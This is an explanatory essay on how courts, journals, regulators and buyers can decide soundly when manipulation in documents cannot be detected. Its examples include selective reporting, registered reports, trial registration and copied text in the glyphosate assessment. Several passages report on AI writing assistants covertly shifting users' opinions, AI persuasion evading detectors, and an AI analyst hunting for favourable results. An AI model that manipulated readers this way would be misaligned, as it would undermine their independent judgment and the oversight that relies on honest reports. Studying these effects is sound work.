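# Decision procedures that stay sound when manipulation in documents cannot be detected

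## Why careful reading cannot reveal all manipulation

A decision procedure is a set of rules for what evidence counts, who weighs it, in what order, and when the result takes effect. Courts, auditors, drug regulators and scientific journals all follow such procedures, and they had to deal with misleading documents long before computers could write them. The problem matters more now because so much paperwork passes through language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), and the practice has spread through politics, law, academia and industry. A purchasing manager may now receive a bid that one model wrote, read another model's summary of it, and ask a third for help in drafting the decision.

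Most of these documents are presumably honest, but neither readers nor software can reliably pick out the ones that are not. Closer reading and better detection software help catch clumsy manipulation, but they cannot catch all of it, because an honest author and a dishonest one can write exactly the same words. People and machines are also poor at noticing influence even when it leaves traces.

### The terms and the question

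Manipulation here means influencing a decision by misleading readers or bypassing their judgment. It requires neither a false statement nor intent. A language model that drops an awkward figure from a summary misleads the reader whether or not anybody wanted it to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, similarly defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they can endorse as their own, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the line between the two lies.

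Two common forms of manipulation are selective reporting and framing. Selective reporting means presenting only the true facts that favour one conclusion. Framing means using wording, order, emphasis or length to change a reader's judgment without changing the facts. For example, "nine in ten patients recovered" and "one in ten patients did not recover" describe the same result.

A decision procedure is sound if, under stated assumptions, its chance of error stays below a stated limit whatever wording the document's author chooses. The limit must hold in the worst case, so a committee that decides well on average because most of the documents it sees are honest does not qualify if a clever enough author can raise its error rate at will. A sound procedure can still make errors, but its designer must state what the limit depends on.

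So the question is how to decide well when one can count on no reader and no detector to catch a misleading document.

### The argument from selection

A buyer must judge a product from a seller's report. A good product passes any given test with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.5. Before reading the report, the buyer thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. The report lists three tests, all passed, and everything in it is true.

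If the seller picked the three tests at random, the probability of this report would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, for a good product and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, for a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's belief that the product is good should rise from 50% to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%.

Now suppose that the seller ran ten tests and reported the best three. The seller can report three passes whenever at least three of the ten tests pass. This is almost certain for a good product. A bad product, which passes each test half the time, has a 56 in 1,024 chance of passing fewer than three, so it produces the same report 94.5% of the time. The buyer's belief that the product is good should therefore rise only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.945), or about 51%.

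| How the seller chose the three tests | Chance of "three passes" if good | Chance if bad | Belief in "good" after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Best three of ten | over 99.9% | 94.5% | 51% |
| Buyer thinks either equally likely | 86% | 54% | 62% |

The text is identical in all three rows. The difference between 85% and 51% comes entirely from how the seller chose the tests, which the report does not show. A detector that reads only the text must return the same verdict on the honest report and the selective one, so any alarm that catches the selective seller also flags the honest one. A three-pass report is some evidence that the seller was selective, since selective sellers produce one about 97% of the time and random ones only 43%, but that evidence is equally strong for every such report.

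A buyer who accepts any product with three reported passes will accept a bad one 12.5% of the time if the seller chooses results at random, and 94.5% of the time if the seller selects favorable ones. The seller therefore controls the buyer's error rate, which a sound procedure must prevent. The buyer could instead ignore the report, pay a laboratory of its own choosing for ten fresh tests, and buy only if at least eight are passes. The buyer would then accept a bad product about 5.5% of the time and reject a good one about 7% of the time. Nothing the seller writes can change these rates, assuming that the laboratory is honest, the seller cannot tamper with the samples, the test results are independent, and the buyer sticks to the threshold.

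A buyer who reads a seller's data with suspicion can still be misled. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses the case where someone holds a large body of genuine data and may leave out any part of it. Gao remarks that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. The sender's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest looks like the complete data of someone with a better case. For example, a seller whose bad product passed ten tests and failed ten can report nine passes and one failure, which is what a good product would typically yield in ten tests. A reported failure therefore doesn't prove that the seller is being candid.

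Imitation leaves the author with a smaller data set, and the reader can see its size. It therefore works only while the reader is unsure how much data the author started with. If the reader knows, then in Gao's model, as in the classic results on disclosure from the 1980s, every attempt to mislead fails. In the product example, a buyer who knows that the seller ran ten tests and was free to report them all will infer that the seven missing results are failures, because the seller would have shown any further pass. The buyer's belief that the product is good then drops below one in ten thousand. (The 51% above applies to a form with room for only three results, where the buyer can infer nothing from the absence of the other seven.) Knowing the number of tests thus lets the buyer reach a conclusion that they could not reach by reading the report alone, however carefully. Readers seldom know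 this number, and they have even less idea how many versions of a summary a language model produced before somebody chose one.

Selection does not always destroy information. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that the highest results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. But readers must allow for the selection to gain from this, and many don't. In the experiments in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is*, a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and took its average as an estimate of the whole. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested an earlier model by Di Tillio and colleagues in the laboratory, with some participants playing a researcher who could manipulate a sample and others an evaluator who had to approve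 the result. The researchers behaved much as theory predicts, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate.

### Why blanket distrust is no answer

A reader who cannot tell from the text whether a document is manipulative might refuse to be persuaded by it. This is safer than trusting it too readily, but it discards a lot of useful information. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees a set of workable policies and puts one forward, and a responder who may lack the expertise to judge it.

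In the paper's leading example, each policy is worth some amount x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, with x drawn at random and averaging 1. If the responder rejects the proposal, both get nothing. About 86% of policies would benefit both sides, so a responder should accept one picked at random. But the proposer picks the policy with the largest x. With three policies to choose from, the largest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, so a responder who cannot evaluate proposals still gains on average by accepting. With four, it averages about 2.08, and that responder does better to reject every proposal.

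Being able to evaluate some proposals helps the responder less than one might hope. Suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal. If the responder always approved when uninformed, the proposer would be tempted to overreach. If the responder always refused when uninformed, a harmful policy could never pass, so the proposer would have no reason to overreach and refusing would be a mistake. The only stable outcome is between these extremes: the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, the uninformed responder approves about 17% of the time, and only 34% of proposals pass overall. Most of the rejected proposals are good for both sides, even though rejecting them is rational.

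The proposer also loses by this. Ali and colleagues calculate that a proposer who let the policy be chosen at random would do about 55% better than one who chose it, because the responder would then accept. Honest authors can therefore gain from procedures that make the selection for them.

### What detectors catch

The selection argument concerns text with no tell-tale features. Much manipulation does have features, such as loaded words, appeals to fear and flattering comparisons, and a detector might catch those. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Persuaficial, to test this in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*. They took passages that human annotators had labelled as persuasive, from news articles, diplomats' posts and an online debating forum, and had four language models rework them in four ways: paraphrase the passage, strengthen its persuasion, make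 the persuasion subtler, or write a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages. The same four models then classified texts as persuasive or not.

Modzelewski and colleagues scored the answers with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses persuasive texts or flags non-persuasive ones. In English, paraphrasing lowered scores by only 0.67% on average compared with the human originals. Scores were 9.75% higher for freely written AI persuasion and 5.33% higher for intensified persuasion, perhaps because models exaggerate when asked to persuade. Subtle rewriting lowered scores by 20.42%. The pattern held for every detector and in the other five languages.

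That drop took only a single instruction to make the persuasion more subtle and harder to detect while keeping the content the same, which is about as little effort as evasion can take. However, the detectors were fairly small models that newer ones have long since overtaken, the passages averaged around 80 words, and the benchmark covers persuasion in general, much of which is legitimate. A stronger detector would probably do better on style, but it would do no better on the three-pass report.

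Omissions are also hard to detect, because a detector has to know what is missing. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests open-source models on news previews whose headline and image mislead by leaving something out. The models often failed to compare the preview with the full story, even though that was the task. After training aimed at that comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat one with 235 billion. A reader who lacks the full story cannot make the comparison at all. In a preliminary test reported in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), an AI judge without the source material rated honest text as more manipulative than misleading text.

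Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider body of evidence. They write that manipulation "can be difficult to detect in practice", which makes it hard to prevent through training, monitoring or safeguards. Training models to be truthful can backfire by rewarding subtler deception. Labels marking content as AI-generated have not proven effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as easily deceived as everyone else.

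### What readers notice

Human judgment may be no better at resisting manipulation, even in people who know what to look out for. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with 2,582 participants, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. As Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants wrote a short essay on a contested issue in a purpose-built word processor. For some of them, a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side offered continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept with the tab key.

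In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. Another used the biased assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5. A third read the model's arguments as a plain list before writing, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from that of writing with the tool. The assistant's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. Attitudes also shifted among the assistant's users who accepted none of its words, about 30% of that group.

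The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinions changed. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

Few participants noticed the AI's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In an earlier experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about social media, some with a slanted assistant. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* reports a shift in both the text and the writers'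 own opinions. According to Bengio and colleagues, under 30% noticed the slant.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, as similar warnings have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. The reason is unknown because the experiments were not designed to isolate a mechanism. Williams-Ceci lists three possible explanations: people may bring their stated attitude into line with what they have just written, they may infer their attitude from it, or the arguments they wrote down may come to mind more easily. All three depend on the act of writing, so they would still operate after a warning changed what people believe about the tool.

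These findings apply only partly to someone reading a finished report. The plain list of arguments, which is the nearest thing in the study to an ordinary document, moved people less, and the researchers measured attitudes only in the short term. The closest match is a decision-maker who drafts the reasons for a decision with an assistant's help, which is now fairly common. The failure of self-report does carry over. People in the study who were influenced said, sincerely, that they were not, so a procedure that asks its members to speak up if they feel manipulated will produce few reports.

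### The objection that influence is harder than it looks

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that these experiments should not worry us much. Simon accepts that AI can persuade people. In one study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, conversations with language models moved political attitudes by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But researchers pay their participants to listen. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to get someone's attention and then change a settled view, and Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives.

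Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Linch (*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, 2026) calls such set-ups contrived and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) asks why a tool that every campaign and intelligence agency can use has had so little visible effect. Bengio and colleagues likewise find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in practice.

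On present evidence, this claim seems right about elections and mass opinion, but it transfers poorly to decisions that rest on documents. A regulator has to read the application and a judge has to read the filing, so the author already has the reader's attention. Often the reader also has no settled view. Bengio and colleagues report one estimate from such a setting, that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. This need not be manipulation, since a clear letter may simply help a deserving customer, but it is the kind of effect of wording on a real decision that the sceptics say is hard to find.

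Simon's objection doesn't affect the selection argument, because the seller with three passes needs neither rhetorical skill nor AI. It bears only on how often readers are persuaded, and therefore on how much a safeguard is worth.

### Being swayed and lacking the facts

When a misleading document leads a reader to a wrong conclusion, either the reader reasoned badly or even a perfect reasoner with the same document would have gone wrong.

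A reader has been swayed when no essential fact was missing but the wording, the order or the act of drafting alongside a biased tool distorted their judgment. Readers can counter this by stripping out the framing, or by settling what would count as a good answer before the document arrives. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he does something similar, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

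If a perfect reasoner would also have gone wrong, the reader lacked the facts, as the buyer with the three-pass report did. Self-discipline cannot help, because the missing information (the seven other results, or just the total of ten) is not in the document. Someone has to find it, make the author provide it, or postpone the irreversible part of the decision until it is available.

Real documents tend to exploit both weaknesses at once, and fixing one can leave the other unchanged. With every adjective removed, the seller's report still lists three passes out of three and omits the other seven results. If the manager sees all ten results but has already drafted the approval with the seller's assistant, the manager may well read them as support for approving.

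## Scientific journals that decide before the results are known

One way to resist a persuasive document is to settle what would count as a good answer before reading it. Some scientific journals go further and make the decision itself in advance. In a format called the registered report, they agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results.

A journal usually receives a study only after it is finished. The authors write the manuscript knowing the results, so if one of their ten measurements came out well, they can present it as their main interest from the start. Reviewers also know the results when they judge the question and method, so they may forgive a weak method because the result is exciting, or criticize a good one because the result is dull.

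### How a registered report works

1. Before collecting data, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and a plan for analysing the data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth answering and whether the plan could answer it. They can ask for changes, such as a larger sample, while there is still time to make them.
3. If the plan passes, the journal accepts the paper in principle. It commits itself to publishing the study whatever the result, provided that the authors follow the plan.
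4. The authors run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that they kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. Authors can add analyses that they thought of later, but must label them as such.

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a study measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Authors who can choose the outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success in about 40% of such studies. Requiring them to name one outcome in advance lowers this to 5%, however well they write. In a registered report, they also have less reason to try to report a success, because the journal has already accepted the paper.

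The format binds reviewers as well. If the buyer requires eight passes in ten fresh laboratory tests, a bad product will succeed about 5.5% of the time. If the buyer would settle for seven whenever the seller's covering letter is good enough, that chance rises to 17%. The letter can achieve this without containing anything false, by making seven seem a reasonable threshold.

This protection depends on the authors not having seen the data before they submit the plan, the data being genuine, and the plan being specific enough that only one analysis satisfies it. Authors can still oversell the findings in the final abstract, which may mislead later readers but no longer helps get the paper accepted.

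### How often hypotheses succeed

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that researchers send their riskier hypotheses to registered reports. Someone who wants to re-run a doubtful finding, and half expects it to fail, has good reason to want a promise of publication first. This could explain much of the gap, but simple arithmetic suggests it cannot explain all of it.

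Without any selection, the share of positive results depends on how many hypotheses are true, how often a study detects a real effect (its power), and how often it reports an effect that isn't there:

share positive = (share true × power) + (share false × false-positive rate)

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. At those rates, 44% positive results would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is believable. But 96% would be impossible, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, only 80% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% without selection, psychologists would have to be right every time and run studies with 96% power. So at 80% power, safer hypotheses could explain the difference between 44% and 80%, but the rest of the gap must come from failures that went unpublished or that authors turned into successes.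 Scheel and colleagues are more cautious and call a reduction in these biases a plausible factor in the difference.

Preregistration, which means publishing a plan without getting a journal to commit to it, seems to do less than getting that commitment. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies and 193 similar studies without preregistration, the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results, though they tended to have larger samples. Journals saw the results before accepting the preregistered studies, so they could still favour positive ones.

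### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine relies mostly on registering trials in advance, without a commitment from journals to publish them. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had entered it in an approved public registry by the time they enrolled the first participant. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. A registry entry names the trial's primary outcome, the main measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment.

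Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 later trials had. The share showing a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell from 57% in the earlier group to 8% in the later one.

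A change in the outcomes measured explains little of the fall, as sorting the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables by type of outcome shows. The later trials did measure deaths, heart attacks and strokes more often, and these may be harder to reduce than blood pressure or the rate at which an artery narrows.

| Trials showing a benefit on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
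|---|---|---|
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |
| Outcome was a clinical event, such as death or stroke | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Outcome was an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with an effective rival instead of a placebo, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% before. Industry involvement was common in the later trials, but would be expected to make positive results more likely. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug has less to add when patients are already doing well. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running trials.

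The best evidence for registration comes from the later group of trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

Even so, Kaplan and Irvin rightly make no causal claim. The sample is small, and a lot changed around 2000. They also defined registration loosely, requiring only that a trial be on the registry before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so some researchers probably declared their outcomes partway through. The 8% figure is also not typical of very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials, or about 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

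### Standards that move to fit the candidate

The journal evidence shows what happens to results, but not whether evaluators shift their standards. A well-known set of hiring experiments in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) seemed to show that they do. Participants assessed men and women for gender-stereotyped jobs. They changed their view of what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

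The original bias has not replicated. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-authored, combined materials from the 2005 paper and a 2007 follow-up in a much more powerful study. Men evaluating candidates for police chief now favoured women overall. Participants who considered themselves highly objective chose criteria that suited the female candidates, the reverse of the original pattern. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to favour men. Tierney and colleagues suggest that people with experience of such studies may have guessed the purpose and overcorrected, and attitudes may also have changed in 15 years.

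The replication did not include the commitment experiment, so only the original paper directly supports that experiment's finding. That finding should carry little weight, because commitment cannot remove a bias that does not appear in larger samples.

Better evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants judged two studies of whether young children do better at home or in day care. One study assigned children at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Before learning the results, some participants said which method they considered more valid. The others marked down the method whose results contradicted their beliefs, but this bias disappeared among those who had committed themselves in advance. This is only one experiment, but the sample was large, Ebersole had registered the prediction in advance, and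 judging a study is closer to judging a document than hiring a police chief is.

### When nobody checks the plan

An advance plan constrains authors only if somebody compares it with what they did. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. Often there is no advance plan. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021, of which only 69% were registered in advance.

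Authors can also ignore the registration rule and submit to another journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that the journal received between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most had registered late, typically by about six months, and 23 had not registered at all. Other journals eventually published 88% of the 176, and 62% of those papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same rule. Only about one in six of the published papers disclosed the late or missing registration.

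Asking authors did not help much either. When the BMJ asked whether a trial had been registered in advance, 60 of the 72 authors whose trials were registered late wrongly answered yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, but a form that relied on their answers would have let all 60 through.

The usual remedy is a public log of changes. Researchers often have good reason to depart from a plan, as when a clinic closes or a measuring device proves faulty, and a dated entry lets readers judge the reason. Authors must not control the log. Blanco and colleagues took each trial's start date from the manuscript instead of the registry because earlier researchers had found authors changing the registry date to make late registration look timely.

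### Vague criteria and criteria that authors can write towards

A plan can also be too loose to constrain the analysis. When researchers gave many teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, the teams reached widely varying conclusions, though each had made defensible choices about how to interpret the question and analyse the data. AI makes it easy to try every such choice, and Hullman cites work in which an instruction in capital letters to support the hypothesis led an AI analyst to search aggressively for a favourable result. A usable plan therefore has to state which calculation will settle the question and what result would mean the answer is no.

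Precise criteria bring a different problem, because authors learn to meet them. Hullman explains this using the economics of contracts. If someone cares about a quality that is hard to observe but rewards an easily observed sign of it, the people being assessed will put their effort into the sign. Hullman concludes that no AI reviewer that relies on such signs can be immune to gaming, and that anyone who proposes one should instead describe how authors are likely to adapt to it.

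Gaming is worst when the criterion concerns what a document contains. If a grant panel awards points for a clear account of the project's risks, every applicant with a language model will supply one, and the points will no longer separate good projects from bad ones. The panel would do better to tie the criterion to an outcome that the application's wording can't change, such as whether the applicants' last three projects delivered what they promised, according to the people who paid for them. Applicants may still game this criterion by promising less, but they would have to change what they do and not just what they write.

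### Treating a checklist as proof of quality

Researchers who build AI tools for reviewing papers increasingly want those tools to check for preregistration, successful replication, or results that survive small changes in the analysis. Hullman accepts simpler machine checks for plagiarism, invented citations and results that the authors' own code cannot reproduce, because a paper that fails one of these has a serious defect. But Hullman's main argument is that passing either kind of check does not show that a paper is good. A false finding can replicate reliably if every attempt repeats the same measurement error, and a real effect can fail to replicate because the studies are too small.

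How useful a sign is also depends on the question. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman tested whether it helps to know that a result was statistically significant or that an exact replication succeeded. Both signs helped in judging how strong an effect was relative to the noise, but not in judging whether the original study had got the direction of the effect right.

Hullman also objects to making preregistration compulsory. Researchers can validly analyse data in ways they did not plan if their statistics account for how they chose the analysis. A strict rule would also penalise exploratory work, in which people do not yet know what to look for. Both are fair points about good science, but they help a sceptical reader less, because correcting for ten attempts requires knowing that there were ten, and a selective author will not reveal this. Preregistration is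 therefore a useful defence against authors who have a reason to hide their failures, even though it is a poor test of whether research is valuable.

### Leaving room for the unexpected

Rigid criteria can also lead people to approve the wrong treatment. One of the two later successes in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the SANDS trial, met its declared target of slowing the thickening of an artery wall. But patients on the treatment had significantly more adverse events, and the trial's own investigators doubted that it would benefit them long-term. In the ACCORD diabetes trial, the treatment had no significant effect on the declared primary outcome. The most important result was a rise in total deaths, which anyone who looked only at the primary outcome would have missed.

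Decision-makers therefore need a way to consider things they did not foresee without letting a persuasive author use it to get around the criterion. One option is to let a late consideration stop or delay an approval but never rescue a proposal that failed. The person who raises it puts it in writing, and someone other than the original decision-maker rules on it. This suits cases where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection. However, a competitor can raise late objections to block a good proposal, so objections should require evidence too.

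### What a usable criterion contains

Hullman suggests that anyone who proposes a test for papers should write down what it measures, what quality it is meant to indicate, which decision it will inform, and how it might mislead. A decision-maker also needs rules for applying the test. The example of the buyer with ten laboratory tests can illustrate the four parts of these rules, which address most of the problems in the cases above.

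| Part | The buyer's version | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Buy only if at least eight of ten samples pass | Settling for seven after a good letter |
| Admissible evidence | Only results from a laboratory that the buyer chose, on samples that the buyer drew | The seller's own three passes counting towards the total |
| Missing evidence | The laboratory replaces a sample lost before testing; a result lost afterwards counts as a failure | Bad results disappearing |
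| Authority to change | One named person who does not deal with the seller, in writing, before any results arrive | The standard moving to fit the results |

People often leave out the rule for missing evidence, which matters more than it seems to. If the seller can have any two results struck out as faulty, and the buyer then asks for 80% passes among the other eight, a bad product gets through 17% of the time instead of 5.5%, although the standard looks the same. Counting every missing result as a failure would prevent this, but it would harm honest sellers. If one sample went astray, a good product would fail about 23% of the time instead of 7%. Replacing samples lost before testing avoids most of that harm, provided that the seller plays no part in losing them.

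If somebody needs to change the criterion after seeing the results, the buyer should apply the new version to fresh samples, because the old results influenced it. The number of new rounds of testing also needs a limit, because even with the threshold unchanged, a bad product that gets two full rounds will pass at least one about 11% of the time.

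## Regulators and judges who adopt text written by an interested party

Fixing criteria in advance protects a decision only if someone with no stake in the outcome applies them. European regulators had a preset four-point scale for rating the reliability of studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. But the companies seeking approval rated the published studies themselves, and the authority presented 58 of their ratings, word for word, as its own in the official assessment.

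An interested party has more influence over a regulator or judge when they adopt its text than when it only persuades them. Readers of the decision take the party's judgments for those of the regulator or judge, who may never have formed any of their own.

### The glyphosate assessment

Companies that want the European Union to renew a pesticide's approval submit a dossier. Authorities in one member state write an assessment report on the dossier, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then puts the report through peer review. The applicants for glyphosate were a coalition of companies that included Monsanto, which had developed the herbicide. Germany was the member state responsible for the report. Its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health risks, and its Environment Agency assessed published studies of the environmental risks.

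In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Within days, BfR said it was not carcinogenic. When a *Guardian* article suggested that the applicants had written much of BfR's evaluation, the German agriculture ministry replied that BfR staff alone had written the assessments in the relevant chapters.

Members of the European Parliament from three political groups later commissioned a check, which the Greens published on 15 January 2019 (Agence Europe, *Pesticides, requirement for independence of authorisation procedure in EU justified*). In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used software to find passages that the assessment shared with the dossier. They classed a shared passage as plagiarism if they judged that it concealed its true author.

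| Part of the assessment | Agency | Copied text | Classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own studies on health | BfR | 81.4% | none |
| Published studies on health | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Published studies on the environment | Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The chapters on the companies' own studies contain the most copied text, but this is not plagiarism because BfR had announced that it would reproduce the companies' descriptions and add its own comments in italics. The chapters on published research had no such marking. BfR replaced the names of two Monsanto reviewers with the heading "Additional comments". It also took its explanation of how it had assessed the published studies largely from the dossier, where the text described Monsanto's approach.

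This misled experts too. The epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser accused BfR of falsifying the contents of studies, apparently without realising that the applicants had written the passages in question.

Burtscher-Schaden works for an environmental group, Global 2000, so the comparison also comes from an interested party. But the amount of shared text is easy to check because the raw data are public, and two outside plagiarism specialists checked samples. The further claim that BfR meant to deceive its readers depends much more on interpretation.

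### The agency's defence

BfR and EFSA rejected the accusation. BfR said that regulators commonly include passages from an application after reviewing them critically, and that European authorities had done the same for more than 450 other substances. Its president added that such reports are exchanged between authorities and need not meet the standards of a scientific publication. EFSA said that its job was to review the manufacturer's assessment and "not to rewrite everything". In *Independence and quality assurance of the European glyphosate assessment* (2019), issued the day before the comparison came out, BfR said that scientific quality was its only criterion for considering a study's results.

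This defence is partly reasonable, because paraphrasing an accurate description of how many rats received which dose would waste an official's time. But a rating is a judgment, and an assessor who copies a rating after checking it and agreeing with it leaves the same text as one who copies it unread. The copied text therefore can't show whether BfR did the critical review it described.

The number of matches gives some indication. If a careful assessor working independently would agree with the applicants about 95% of the time, the chance of agreeing on all 58 ratings would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. If the ratings were easy enough for 99% agreement, the chance would be 56%. The ratings do not look that easy. They included "not reliable" for every study that linked glyphosate to a higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, yet IARC's experts thought these studies raised a suspicion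 that glyphosate causes cancer in humans.

The Environment Agency worked on the same application and copied almost nothing, so the report's format did not force anyone to copy. The agency described its method in its own words, set out the applicants' approach beside it, and gave each study its own score.

### What the copying did to the cancer assessment

BfR also repeated errors from passages that it had openly attributed to the companies. In one study, the numbers of mice with malignant lymphoma were 0 in the control group and 1, 2 and 5 at rising doses. The companies wrote that the treatment had caused none of these lymphomas. BfR agreed in the version it released for public consultation in 2014, which reported no increase in malignant lymphoma. The summary volume of an earlier draft had mentioned an increase. In March 2015 BfR changed its finding to a weak increase that was not statistically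 significant. Five months later it reported that the increase with dose was statistically significant.

The same counts can support both of the last two statements, depending on the test. If the groups were equal in size and glyphosate had no effect, each affected mouse would be equally likely to be in any group. A test that compares only the highest-dose group with the control group uses five affected mice, all in the same group. The chance of all five falling in the same one of those two groups would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. A test for a trend across all four groups also uses the affected mice in the two middle groups, and the chance of a trend at least this steep in either direction would be only about 1.5%.

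When BfR re-examined the mouse studies, it found eight significant increases in tumours, seven of which it had missed because it had relied on the companies' statistics. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden conclude that copying explains why BfR and IARC disagreed.

That goes too far. BfR maintains that its cancer assessment rested mainly on this re-examination of the original studies, not on the disputed report. It attributed the increases to chance and still concluded that glyphosate was not carcinogenic. Copying evidently let errors through, but correcting them did not change the conclusion. The re-examination does not prove that the conclusion was right, however, because BfR carried it out in August 2015, after publicly committing itself in March. Comparing texts cannot settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, which depends on evidence from mice and farmers.

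### A safety review under borrowed names

Fifteen years before the glyphosate assessment put company text under a regulator's name, a journal article had put company text under the names of independent scientists. The article, a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in April 2000, concluded that the glyphosate product Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that documents released in a US court case showed that Monsanto employees had written the article without being named as authors. In a 2015 email quoted by California Insider, a Monsanto employee proposed handling a new review the same way, with outside experts who "would just edit & sign their names so to speak".

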